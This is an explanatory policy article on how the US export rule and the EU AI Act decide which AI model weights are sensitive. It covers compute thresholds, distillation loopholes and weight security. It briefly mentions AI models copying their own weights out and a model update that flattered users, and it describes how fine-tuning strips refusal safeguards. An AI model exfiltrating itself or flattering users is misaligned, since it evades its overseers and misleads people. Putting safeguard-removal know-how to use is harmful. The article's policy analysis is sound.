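# How institutions decide which AI model weights are sensitive

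## What model weights are and why institutions restrict them

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns in training. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, starts with billions of random numbers. A training program feeds it text, measures how badly it predicts each next fragment of a word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of fragments, the numbers encode nearly everything the model can do. In a 2024 report on protecting weights, the research institute RAND defines them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. The rest of a working model is a program that combines the weights with a user's input, and such programs are easy to get, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

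Between 2024 and late 2026, governments, AI companies and custodians of confidential data began restricting some model weights while letting others circulate freely. Sensitive weights are those that an institution guards against copying, licenses for export or keeps unpublished because of what they can do or what they contain. Institutions disagree a good deal about which weights are sensitive.

### Holding the weights and using the service

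The files are large but not hard to move. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the engineers' word for weights). The company stores the weights in a 4-bit format, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. At half a byte per weight, that comes to 1.4 terabytes. The software developer Simon Willison put the actual download at 1.56 terabytes in a blog post, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). An ordinary external hard drive can hold that much, and a one-gigabit internet connection can transfer it in about three and a half hours. A model with 100 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up only 200 gigabytes.

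Running such a model is harder than copying it. The machine listed on the Kimi K3 model card is a data-centre server with Nvidia B300 chips. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that the added risk comes mostly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning the largest published models takes expertise. That seems right for fine-tuning but less so for plain use, because people can rent access to a model that someone else runs. When Moonshot published the weights, Willison counted seven companies already renting out Kimi K3 through a single marketplace.

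Most people never handle model weights. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) describes how American frontier developers have traditionally kept the weights on their own servers and sold access to the models, which are called closed-weight models. A customer sends in text and gets text back, and the developer can check who the customer is, filter requests and answers, watch for patterns of abuse and close the account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that once somebody else holds the weights, they can trivially switch off filters that sit outside the model. Nobody can monitor use centrally, and outsiders find it hard even to learn how far a model has spread.

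The safeguards inside the model are not much stronger. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in training, through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model at a small fraction of the original cost. Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model again to undo this. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically puts a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay intact, which would explain why it takes so little effort to remove. Researchers have tried to make open-weight models resist such tampering, but the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites work that reversed these protections by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites evidence that the best methods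 for making a model "unlearn" a subject withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training. Filtering dangerous material out of the data before training seems to hold up better, since the model has less dangerous knowledge to recover, but results vary with the subject and with how developers do the filtering. Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal laborious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that attackers may use open weights to look for weaknesses in similar closed models.

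*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that fine-tuning is a poor reason to single out open weights. It cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues used fine-tuning to strip the safeguards from both Llama 2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed one. They altered GPT-3.5 Turbo through a fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to customers, and most commercial providers offer something similar. The experiment shows that closed models can be vulnerable too, but a provider that runs the fine-tuning can inspect the training examples, refuse the job, or withdraw the altered model afterwards. A developer can do none of these things when someone fine-tunes downloaded weights on their own computer.

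A developer also cannot recall model weights once they are published. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used closed model, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than 3 million downloads a month, which OpenAI could not have recalled. Legal tools can limit access to some published models, but they do not remove private copies. NTIA, the telecommunications policy agency in the US Commerce Department, observed in 2024 that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects whether a takedown request can work.

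### What a "sensitive" label can trigger

The least intrusive consequence of treating weights as sensitive is stricter storage. The developer, or a government acting through a rule or contract, requires stronger protection for the file, such as access for fewer employees, encryption, isolated machines and safeguards against insiders. RAND grades such protection from SL1 to SL5 by the strength of the attacker it should stop. In the European Union, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the exfiltration of parameters from the most powerful class of models, including by the model itself, as a serious incident that the provider must document and report.

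An export licence is a government's permission to send weights abroad, and sometimes to share them with foreigners at home. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence before it could provide two of its models to any foreign person, inside or outside the country (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). A ban on publication stops anyone from posting the weights but lets the developer keep selling the model as a service. Under pre-release review, a government agency examines the model before launch. Depending on the arrangement, the agency may only comment, or it may delay or block the launch. Official secrecy is the strictest of these restrictions. The weights become classified, and only people with clearance may handle them, on approved computers. It is the natural treatment for a model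 that a government has trained on secrets.

These measures have costs, so the choice of criterion matters. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model, independent researchers could do safety work on a near-frontier model, which Casper and colleagues count among the benefits of openness. The *Singapore Consensus* acknowledges that keeping some models closed might seriously hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power. In 2024, the US agency NTIA considered restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the field while building the capacity to respond, and simply promoting openness. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised against restriction at that time. Models have become much more capable since, so that advice matters less now than the reasoning behind it, which is that a restriction should follow from evidence about the model in question.

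### Five kinds of criterion

Some institutions judge sensitivity by a model's size, measured either by its number of parameters or by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The 2025 US export rule, for instance, set its threshold at 10^26 operations. Regulators like size because bigger models have tended to be more capable and because the developer knows it early, though it doesn't directly measure danger.

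Testing a model's capabilities assesses the danger directly. Evaluators check whether the model can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and stricter rules apply above a set level of ability, called the capability threshold. A more general measure is pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories set themselves limits based partly on this measure. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likes pretraining loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that it does not capture what a model gains later from reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded for success.

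Data provenance means where the training data came from and what restrictions it carried. A small and fairly weak model can be sensitive for this reason alone if it was trained on hospital records and might reproduce them, or if it was trained on data about dangerous viruses that the model's users could not otherwise obtain.

An institution can also consider a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what available models and tools already make possible. If a comparable model is free to download, restricting the weights of another protects little. Sensitive weights may therefore stop being sensitive once comparable models are released.

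The oldest test comes from export control and covers dual-use goods, which have both civilian uses and military or seriously harmful ones. A precision machine tool can make car parts or missile parts, so the licensing officer asks who is buying it and what for. Applied to weights, the same test would let a hospital in an allied country have the file but not a foreign army's laboratory.

Institutions combine these. A common arrangement uses size to decide which models deserve a closer look and capability to decide what happens to them.

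### How to estimate training compute

For language models there is a standard estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token, which is a word or a fragment of one. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains the count in an appendix. To process a token, the model performs one multiplication and one addition with each parameter. Training then runs backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations, or four, bringing the total to six. The estimate leaves out the attention mechanism, which relates the words of a text to one another, because it usually took less than a tenth of the total computation in the models the paper examined.

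Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion, or 9 × 10^24, operations. Training one with 500 billion parameters on 34 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10^26, about eleven times as many and just over the threshold in the 2025 US rule.

The European Commission also accepts estimates of training compute based on hardware, which multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. With the values it uses for Nvidia's H100 chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation), 100,000 chips would take a little over three weeks to perform 10^26 operations.

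Many recent models need a correction. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups, the "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time, so that 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active for any one token. The idle ones do no arithmetic, and the research group Epoch AI accordingly counts only the active experts in its estimates. The difference is large, as figures from *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, and from the Kimi Team's report *Kimi K2* (2025) show:

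| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Compute, active only | Compute if all counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^25 |

Trinity Large has fifty times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B but took less compute to train. A rule based on parameter count would therefore rank the two models in the opposite order from one based on training compute.

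Reinforcement learning complicates the calculation further, because the model must first generate the attempts it then learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate each token, another to compare it with a reference model, and the usual training computation. The total is roughly 10 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. As developers use more compute for this stage, an estimate based only on the pretraining text misses more of the total.

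### Four questions to put to a criterion

Some criteria for deciding whether weights are sensitive are easier to check before release than others. Developers can estimate training compute early, and the European Commission accepts estimates made before training ends if they are accurate to within 30%. Outsiders have more difficulty because laboratories usually keep the figure secret. Testing capability requires a finished or nearly finished model, and for open weights a fair test has to include what the model can do after a hostile user has fine-tuned it. The end-use test requires a recipient whom somebody can vet, which a public download doesn't have.

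Developers, evaluators and buyers can game the criteria for restricting weights. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a parent model to pass on its abilities. The Commission's guidelines do not count the parent's compute, so the smaller model can gain much of the parent's skill with a far lower compute total. An evaluator who wants a low capability score can make only a half-hearted attempt to draw out the ability being tested. A buyer can lie about the end use or resell what they bought.

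A fixed compute threshold can fail to track danger in two ways as models improve. First, it covers more models each year, whether or not they are still remarkable. Epoch AI identified Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 operations and projected about 30 by the start of 2027. Second, it misses some strong models. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some at the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that regulators lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25, and McCandlish also wants them to consider what models can do.

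The criterion used to classify weights as sensitive also affects when they stop being sensitive. A number written into a regulation applies until somebody amends it. A capability threshold can keep a model restricted long after equally capable models have become free to download. A relative test lifts the restriction automatically as the field catches up, but the timing then depends on whichever developer publishes next, quite possibly one in another country. Restrictions based on data provenance may never end, because a patient's records will be as private in ten years as they are today, even if the model that memorised them looks weak by then.

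## The 2025 US export rule and its computing threshold

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added model weights to the US export control list. The rule was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on dual-use goods and technology. Most of the rule concerned chips. It limited how many advanced processors buyers in most countries could import, and BIS set the allowances for approved data centres in those countries to stay about a year behind the size needed to train the best models. The control on weights closed a second route to frontier models, since a buyer who cannot train one can still run a copy.

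### What classification 4E091 covered

American exporters look up an item's classification number to find out whether it needs a licence. BIS created the number 4E091 for the parameters of closed-weight models trained with 10^26 or more operations. The rule defined parameters as any values a model learns in training. It counted the arithmetic operations in the original training run and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and curate the training data. A developer who used 8 × 10^25 operations in the first stage and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would therefore have crossed the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

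Closed models built on open ones needed a special provision. A hospital might download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on its own records and keep the result to itself. If the original had taken more than 10^26 operations, so had the hospital's private version, and a few hours of fine-tuning would have produced export-controlled weights. BIS avoided this by exempting additional training up to a limit:

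limit = 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of T, whichever is higher

Here T is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one. The percentage sets the limit once T exceeds 8 × 10^25. If T were 2 × 10^26, a company could add 5 × 10^25 operations to an open model and still export the result freely. BIS described the exempt training as "relatively small". That was fair if 2 × 10^25 is compared with 10^26, but it is nearly seven times the estimate given earlier for the whole training of Kimi K2, which Moonshot released later in 2025.

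### Who needed a licence

The licence requirement applied worldwide. A company needed permission to send 4E091 weights to any other country, to pass them on from there to a third, or to transfer them to someone else within a foreign country. BIS justified this breadth on the grounds that after a single leak, whoever has the file can immediately send copies anywhere.

Officials were to presume denial for most of the world and approval for eighteen places. Thirteen were Canada and twelve European countries: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland. The other five were Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, New Zealand and Australia. Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India were not on the list.

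Companies with headquarters in the United States or one of the eighteen countries could usually skip the licence application. An exception let them store the weights anywhere except Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), which include China and Russia. The building where they stored the weights had to meet three of the rule's security guidelines. An American cloud company could have kept a controlled model in São Paulo to serve Brazilian customers, but a Brazilian company that wanted its own copy would probably have been refused a licence. The Brazilian company could still have used the model over the internet, because BIS put no new restrictions on access through apps or programming interfaces.

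US export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, called a deemed export. BIS waived the new requirement for employees of companies based in the United States or the eighteen favoured places, so an Indian engineer at a Californian laboratory could have kept working with the weights.

BIS extended the rule to models trained abroad by using the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims jurisdiction over some foreign goods made with American technology. BIS reasoned that nobody could perform 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers were using chips made with US technology. If a data centre in France trained a closed model above the threshold on such chips, US export law applied to the weights wherever they were sent. The French owner would have needed an American licence to give them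 to a Brazilian firm.

The weights remained controlled even after further training on uncontrolled hardware or quantization, which means storing each number in fewer bits. The regulation's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, also contains a warning to cloud providers. A provider that rented out computing power to train a 4E091 model for a customer based outside the favoured places was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply. A provider that did neither risked liability for aiding a violation.

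### Why published weights stayed free

BIS exempted open-weight models of any size. The agency knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for now. Small research groups could study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small companies could build products that the big laboratories lacked the expertise to build. BIS gave the example of translation software, where small firms had built many of the leading applications on open-weight models.

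BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. This exemption rested on marginal risk, since nobody has a reason to steal a closed model if a better one is free to download. The US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy were to determine the cutoff, and companies could rely on their opinion, classify their own models or ask BIS for a ruling.

The formal wording does not quite achieve this. It exempts a closed model if training it took fewer operations than would be needed to match the best published model on a combination of widely used benchmarks. If matching that model would take 2 × 10^26 operations, the threshold for closed models rises from 10^26 to 2 × 10^26, as intended. But if a laboratory finds a more efficient method and publishes an excellent model that took only 10^25 operations, matching it now takes about 10^25. That is below the original threshold,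 so the rule exempts no additional models. Read literally, it would still require a licence for a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, even if that model were worse than the published one.

The adjustment could raise the threshold as open models improved, but it could not lower it. BIS would have had to amend the rule to cover a closed model that reached the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations.

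### Why BIS counted operations

BIS wanted to control capability and chose compute as a "reasonable proxy" for it. It cited research showing that a model's performance depends largely on its number of parameters, the size of its dataset and the compute used to train it. Researchers disagreed about whether extra compute should go into more parameters or more data, but they generally agreed that more compute produces a better model if the architecture stays the same. Developers also set a compute budget before they start training. BIS added that better measures might emerge and that it would consider them.

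The condition about a fixed architecture matters a good deal here because architectures and training methods soon change. The agency relied on that fact in its own defence of open models, arguing that they were weaker partly because closed developers had secret algorithmic advances that got more capability out of the same compute.

BIS argued that controlling the weights of models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would achieve little, because those weights were already stored all over the world and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts expected the next generation of models, at 10^26 operations, to make it much easier to do things that threaten national security.

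The threshold of 10^26 operations came from Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies training a model with more operations than that to tell the government about the training, who held the weights and how they were protected. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Both figures were to apply until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model at the time, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, roughly a fifth of the general threshold.

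A reporting threshold can be rough, because a mistake means some extra paperwork for a company. The Diffusion Rule used the same number to decide whether a company could send its product abroad. President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, but the 10^26 threshold still appears elsewhere, including in California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, and in China's 2026 draft export list.

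### A rule that BIS never enforced

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status, arguments that did not concern the level of the compute threshold.

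The regulations remained in place for another year and a half, until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded them in November 2026 in a rule mostly about chips. That rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires licences for chips going to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and the other D:5 countries. It also confirms that BIS never enforced the 2025 rule.

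There are therefore no licensing decisions under 4E091 to study. The threshold probably would have covered no models at first, since Grok-3, the first known model above it, came out a month after the rule took effect. BIS intended this, as it was aiming at the next generation of models. The threshold became a problem later, as developers learned to build more capable models with less computing power.

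### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

That trend is hard to measure because within months or a few years the best models score near the top of a benchmark, which then no longer distinguishes between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) uses a statistical model to place the difficulty of many benchmarks and the capability of AI models on a single scale. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can then be compared through the benchmarks they share with other models. Epoch AI describes the next step as combining these capability scores with data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better software.

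Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which is faster than earlier studies had found but broadly consistent with them. If an ability costs 10^26 operations today, its cost after t years is

10^26 / 6^t

The table below turns this into hardware, starting from the earlier example of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for a little over three weeks.

| Years later | Operations for the same ability | H100 chips needed to finish in the same time |
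|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2,800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 460 |

At this rate, the computing needed for a given ability fell about 27-fold in the 22 months between the Diffusion Rule's publication and its formal rescission. If the abilities that worried BIS appeared at 10^26 operations in early 2025, a developer could have reproduced them with under 4 × 10^24 operations by the end of 2026, far below the threshold.

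The sixfold figure is an average, and a developer who tries the latest published methods on a few hundred chips may gain less. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, the mixture-of-experts design makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. The lower rows of the table are therefore less reliable than the upper ones.

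Kaplan's statement that most Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations is more direct evidence, since it concerns frontier models. If 4E091 had been in force, it would not have required Anthropic to get a licence to export the weights of most of that year's models. These were closed American models at or near the frontier, the kind BIS had set out to control.

Kaplan also noted that public estimates of the compute behind these models had typically been too high. Any analysis that relied on them would understate algorithmic efficiency, because it would attribute to compute some of the progress that came from better methods.

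The news prompted a short debate on the forum LessWrong. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reported Anthropic's clarification that the totals included reinforcement learning, and called them "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. If frontier models need less compute than assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depended on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. The totals applied to "most" Claude models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Nesov guessed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods had since become about three times as efficient, in which case reproducing it would still take about 10^26.

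Nesov's figures are guesses, but the distinction is useful. A threshold of 10^26 operations could miss most frontier models and still catch the strongest. By the same reasoning, though, the protection is temporary. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, another threefold gain takes about seven months, and training a copy of Fable 5.0 would then require much less computing than the threshold.

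### The case for a compute threshold

The main advantage of counting operations is that a developer can estimate the total before training begins, when the weights are still random numbers and worthless to a thief. If the planned compute exceeds the threshold, the company can secure its machines and apply for licences before the weights are worth stealing. A capability test comes too late for this because the model must already be trained enough to test.

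Compute is also hard to dispute for anyone with access to the records. Training logs show how many chips ran and for how long, and a company that rents its chips has invoices too. A company can more easily contest the result of a capability test, because it depends on the prompts, the tools the model may use and how hard the evaluators try. A compute threshold is also clear to small developers. A university group with two hundred chips knows without legal advice that it is far below 10^26 operations.

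Outsiders do not know a model's training compute with this certainty. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26 operations, then revised the guess after Anthropic's disclosure. A regulator that enforces a compute threshold therefore needs the power to demand the developer's figures, and preferably to check them against the chips used.

Most defenders of compute thresholds now want them used only as a first filter, before capability tests. Under the Diffusion Rule, crossing 10^26 operations led directly to a licence requirement, with a presumption of denial for most of the world. The only capability criterion was whether an open model could do as much.

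A filter should be set low, because missing a dangerous model, which then goes unexamined, is much worse than wasting time evaluating a harmless one. A threshold of 10^26 operations looks too high for this purpose in late 2026. The European Union chose 10^25. However, the computing needed to reach a given ability falls sixfold a year, so a threshold ten times lower would catch the same abilities for only about fifteen months longer. A regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold and examine more models each time, many of them ordinary.

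Even a low computing threshold misses small models that are dangerous because of their training data. The separate 10^23 threshold for biological models in the 2023 executive order was an early attempt to address this.

### Distillation and compute spent in use

Lowering the threshold does little to close the gap created by distillation. Suppose the developer of the 500-billion-parameter model from the previous section, which took 1.02 × 10^26 operations to train, uses it to generate a trillion tokens of worked solutions. The developer then trains a 50-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens that include those solutions. By the standard formula, training the smaller model takes 3 × 10^24 operations, far below the threshold, yet the model may have much of the parent's skill at the tasks in those solutions.

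BIS's count excludes collecting and curating training data, which arguably includes having a parent model write examples. Counting that step would change little. Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so the trillion tokens would add 10^24 operations and bring the total to 4 × 10^24. The smaller model would cross 10^26 only if BIS also counted all of the parent's training. That would be far too broad, because every model that learned from a controlled parent would then be controlled too, even a customer-service bot trained on a few thousand of the parent's answers.

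The rule's treatment of online access made distillation even easier. A company in a country that could not get a licence for the weights could pay for online access to the model, collect its answers and train its own model on them. The rule's limits on chips would have slowed this training, but a small model takes few chips to train.

A training threshold also leaves out the compute used when a model is run. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, or make several attempts and choose the best, and they generally do better on hard problems when they use more compute this way. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a thousand-token answer. If it makes a hundred attempts of 100,000 tokens each, it uses 2 × 10^18, ten thousand times as many. The weights and their export classification are the same in both cases, but a user who can run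 the hundred attempts may be able to solve problems that a user limited to the short answer cannot. A training threshold based on how models perform when they answer quickly would therefore underestimate what a user with more computing power can do with the weights.

Defenders can reply that whoever steals or imports the weights must supply this extra compute, which is expensive and which export controls on chips can limit. This argument holds for a small criminal group but is weaker for a government with its own data centres, and the US chip controls originally targeted foreign military and intelligence services.

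Reinforcement learning is hard to classify as either use or training, because the model's practice attempts look like ordinary use while it is writing them and like training data afterwards. BIS counted "any subsequent training" but not the collection of data, so a developer close to the threshold could have argued that generating the attempts was data collection. Leaving out the generation would reduce the count for that stage from the 10 operations per parameter per token described earlier to 8. The reduction would be larger for a developer who generates many attempts and trains on only a few.

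## The European Union's test for models with systemic risk

The European Union also counts operations, but it treats the count as evidence, which a company may contest. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", roughly those that rival the best available and could cause large-scale harm. These duties include protecting the weights. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office.

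### A presumption that the provider can contest

A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission may specify benchmarks for judging this. For now the main criterion is training compute, because under Article 51 any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have such capabilities.

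A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, providers should estimate the total training compute before the main training run, so the notification can be due before training starts.

A provider that thinks its model should not be classified as having systemic risk can argue this in the notification. It has to supply benchmark results, or forecasts if the model is unfinished, and the guidelines strongly advise adding details of the architecture and training data. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the extra duties apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, these duties end, but it can reverse its decision if the facts change substantially.

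Under the guidelines, a provider cannot avoid the classification by pointing to safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. This is sensible for weights, because a thief can remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model that took fewer than 10^25 operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

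| Criterion | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Size |
| Quality or size of the dataset | Data |
| Training compute, or the cost, time or energy of training | Size |
| Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Ability |
| Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, adaptability to new tasks and access to tools | Ability |
| Impact on the EU market through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Market reach |
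| Number of registered end-users | Market reach |

The annex sets no formula for combining its criteria. A provider designated in this way can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after each refusal.

The two criteria on reach have little to do with theft, because a stolen file is equally dangerous whether the model had ten customers or ten million. They make more sense for the Act's wider concerns, such as a flaw that spreads through thousands of businesses. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published an outside study of reach alone, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025).

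Only a general-purpose model can be designated, even under the ability criteria, which look better suited to small, dangerous models. According to the guidelines, a model that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, such as modelling the weather or playing chess, is not general-purpose even if it took 10^24 operations to train. A model that only designs viruses would probably not be general-purpose either, however dangerous its weights.

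### Counting compute when someone modifies a model

The EU counts more kinds of computation towards a model's training total than BIS did. Recital 111 of the Act, part of its explanatory preamble, includes synthetic data generation along with pretraining and fine-tuning. If a large model writes worked solutions for a smaller one to learn from, the computation used to write them counts towards the smaller model's total.

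Whether Kimi K3 crosses the threshold of 10^25 operations depends on training details that only Moonshot knows for certain. With 104 billion active parameters, the model would reach the threshold at about 16 trillion training tokens. If Moonshot used 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did for Kimi K2, pretraining took 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, and a modest amount of reinforcement learning would push the total over.

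Someone who modifies another company's model can become the provider of the modified model, with duties of their own. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines sets the threshold for the compute used in the modification at one-third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure and the original model has systemic risk, the guidelines use one-third of 10^25 floating-point operations instead.

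Suppose a developer publishes a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 50 trillion tokens. By the standard formula, training took 3 × 10^25 operations, so the model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The threshold at which a company modifying the model becomes a provider is a third of that, 10^25 operations. A software company downloads the weights and trains them further on 5 trillion tokens of code. This takes 3 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of the original, so the company does not become a provider. Training on 20 trillion tokens instead would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, 40% of the original. The company would then be the provider of a new model with systemic risk and have to notify the Commission.

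If someone else fine-tunes the same weights on 100 examples of 1,000 tokens each to stop the model from refusing requests, the training takes 6 × 10^16 operations, less than a hundred-millionth of the amount that would make this person a provider. The rule depends on how much compute a modification uses, which indicates very little about how much more dangerous the model becomes.

The Commission deliberately set a high threshold so that businesses could adapt models without taking on the paperwork required of a frontier laboratory. The original developer also remains responsible for anticipating tampering, though it cannot recall altered copies.

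The rules are stricter when a company distills its own model than when a competitor does. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the guidelines treat smaller variants of a larger model as general-purpose models if the larger one met the test. A competitor's distilled model still gets a new compute count.

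### What the classification means for weights

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out what counts as adequate. Companies that follow the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, and others must show that their own methods are adequate.

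Under the sixth commitment of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each company writes a "Security Goal" naming the attackers that its defences should stop. The list must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The Code does not name foreign intelligence services, so a company has to defend against them only if it expects them to attack. The company must consider the model's current and expected capabilities, which makes it hard to leave these services out for a frontier model, but the Code sets no fixed security level like those on RAND's scale.

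The measures for unreleased weights are more specific. Companies keep a register of every device that stores a copy and set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices. They encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory. They run background checks on staff who might get access, limit how fast data can leave through software interfaces, and isolate models that might copy themselves out. A company may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same objective.

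The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model with downloadable weights. Because the Code compares capabilities directly, it avoids the flaw in BIS's similar exemption. But it does not specify which capabilities to compare. A closed model could be worse than a downloadable one at most tasks but much better at finding software vulnerabilities, and a careless reading of the exemption would leave its weights unprotected.

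The security duties end when the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights. The other duties continue after publication, and open-source models with systemic risk lose the paperwork exemptions that smaller open models have. The Act does not prohibit publishing such weights. Under the Code, a developer may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it can choose to withhold the weights at first as a precaution. The developer makes the initial decision, which the Commission can challenge.

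These duties may apply even to models that a company never releases, as Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. The Commission's FAQ gives the example of a model used in internal processes that are essential for providing a service to others.

The European Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which publicly refused to sign, is not listed, nor are DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. These four companies have published some of the most widely used open weights.

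### The first months of enforcement

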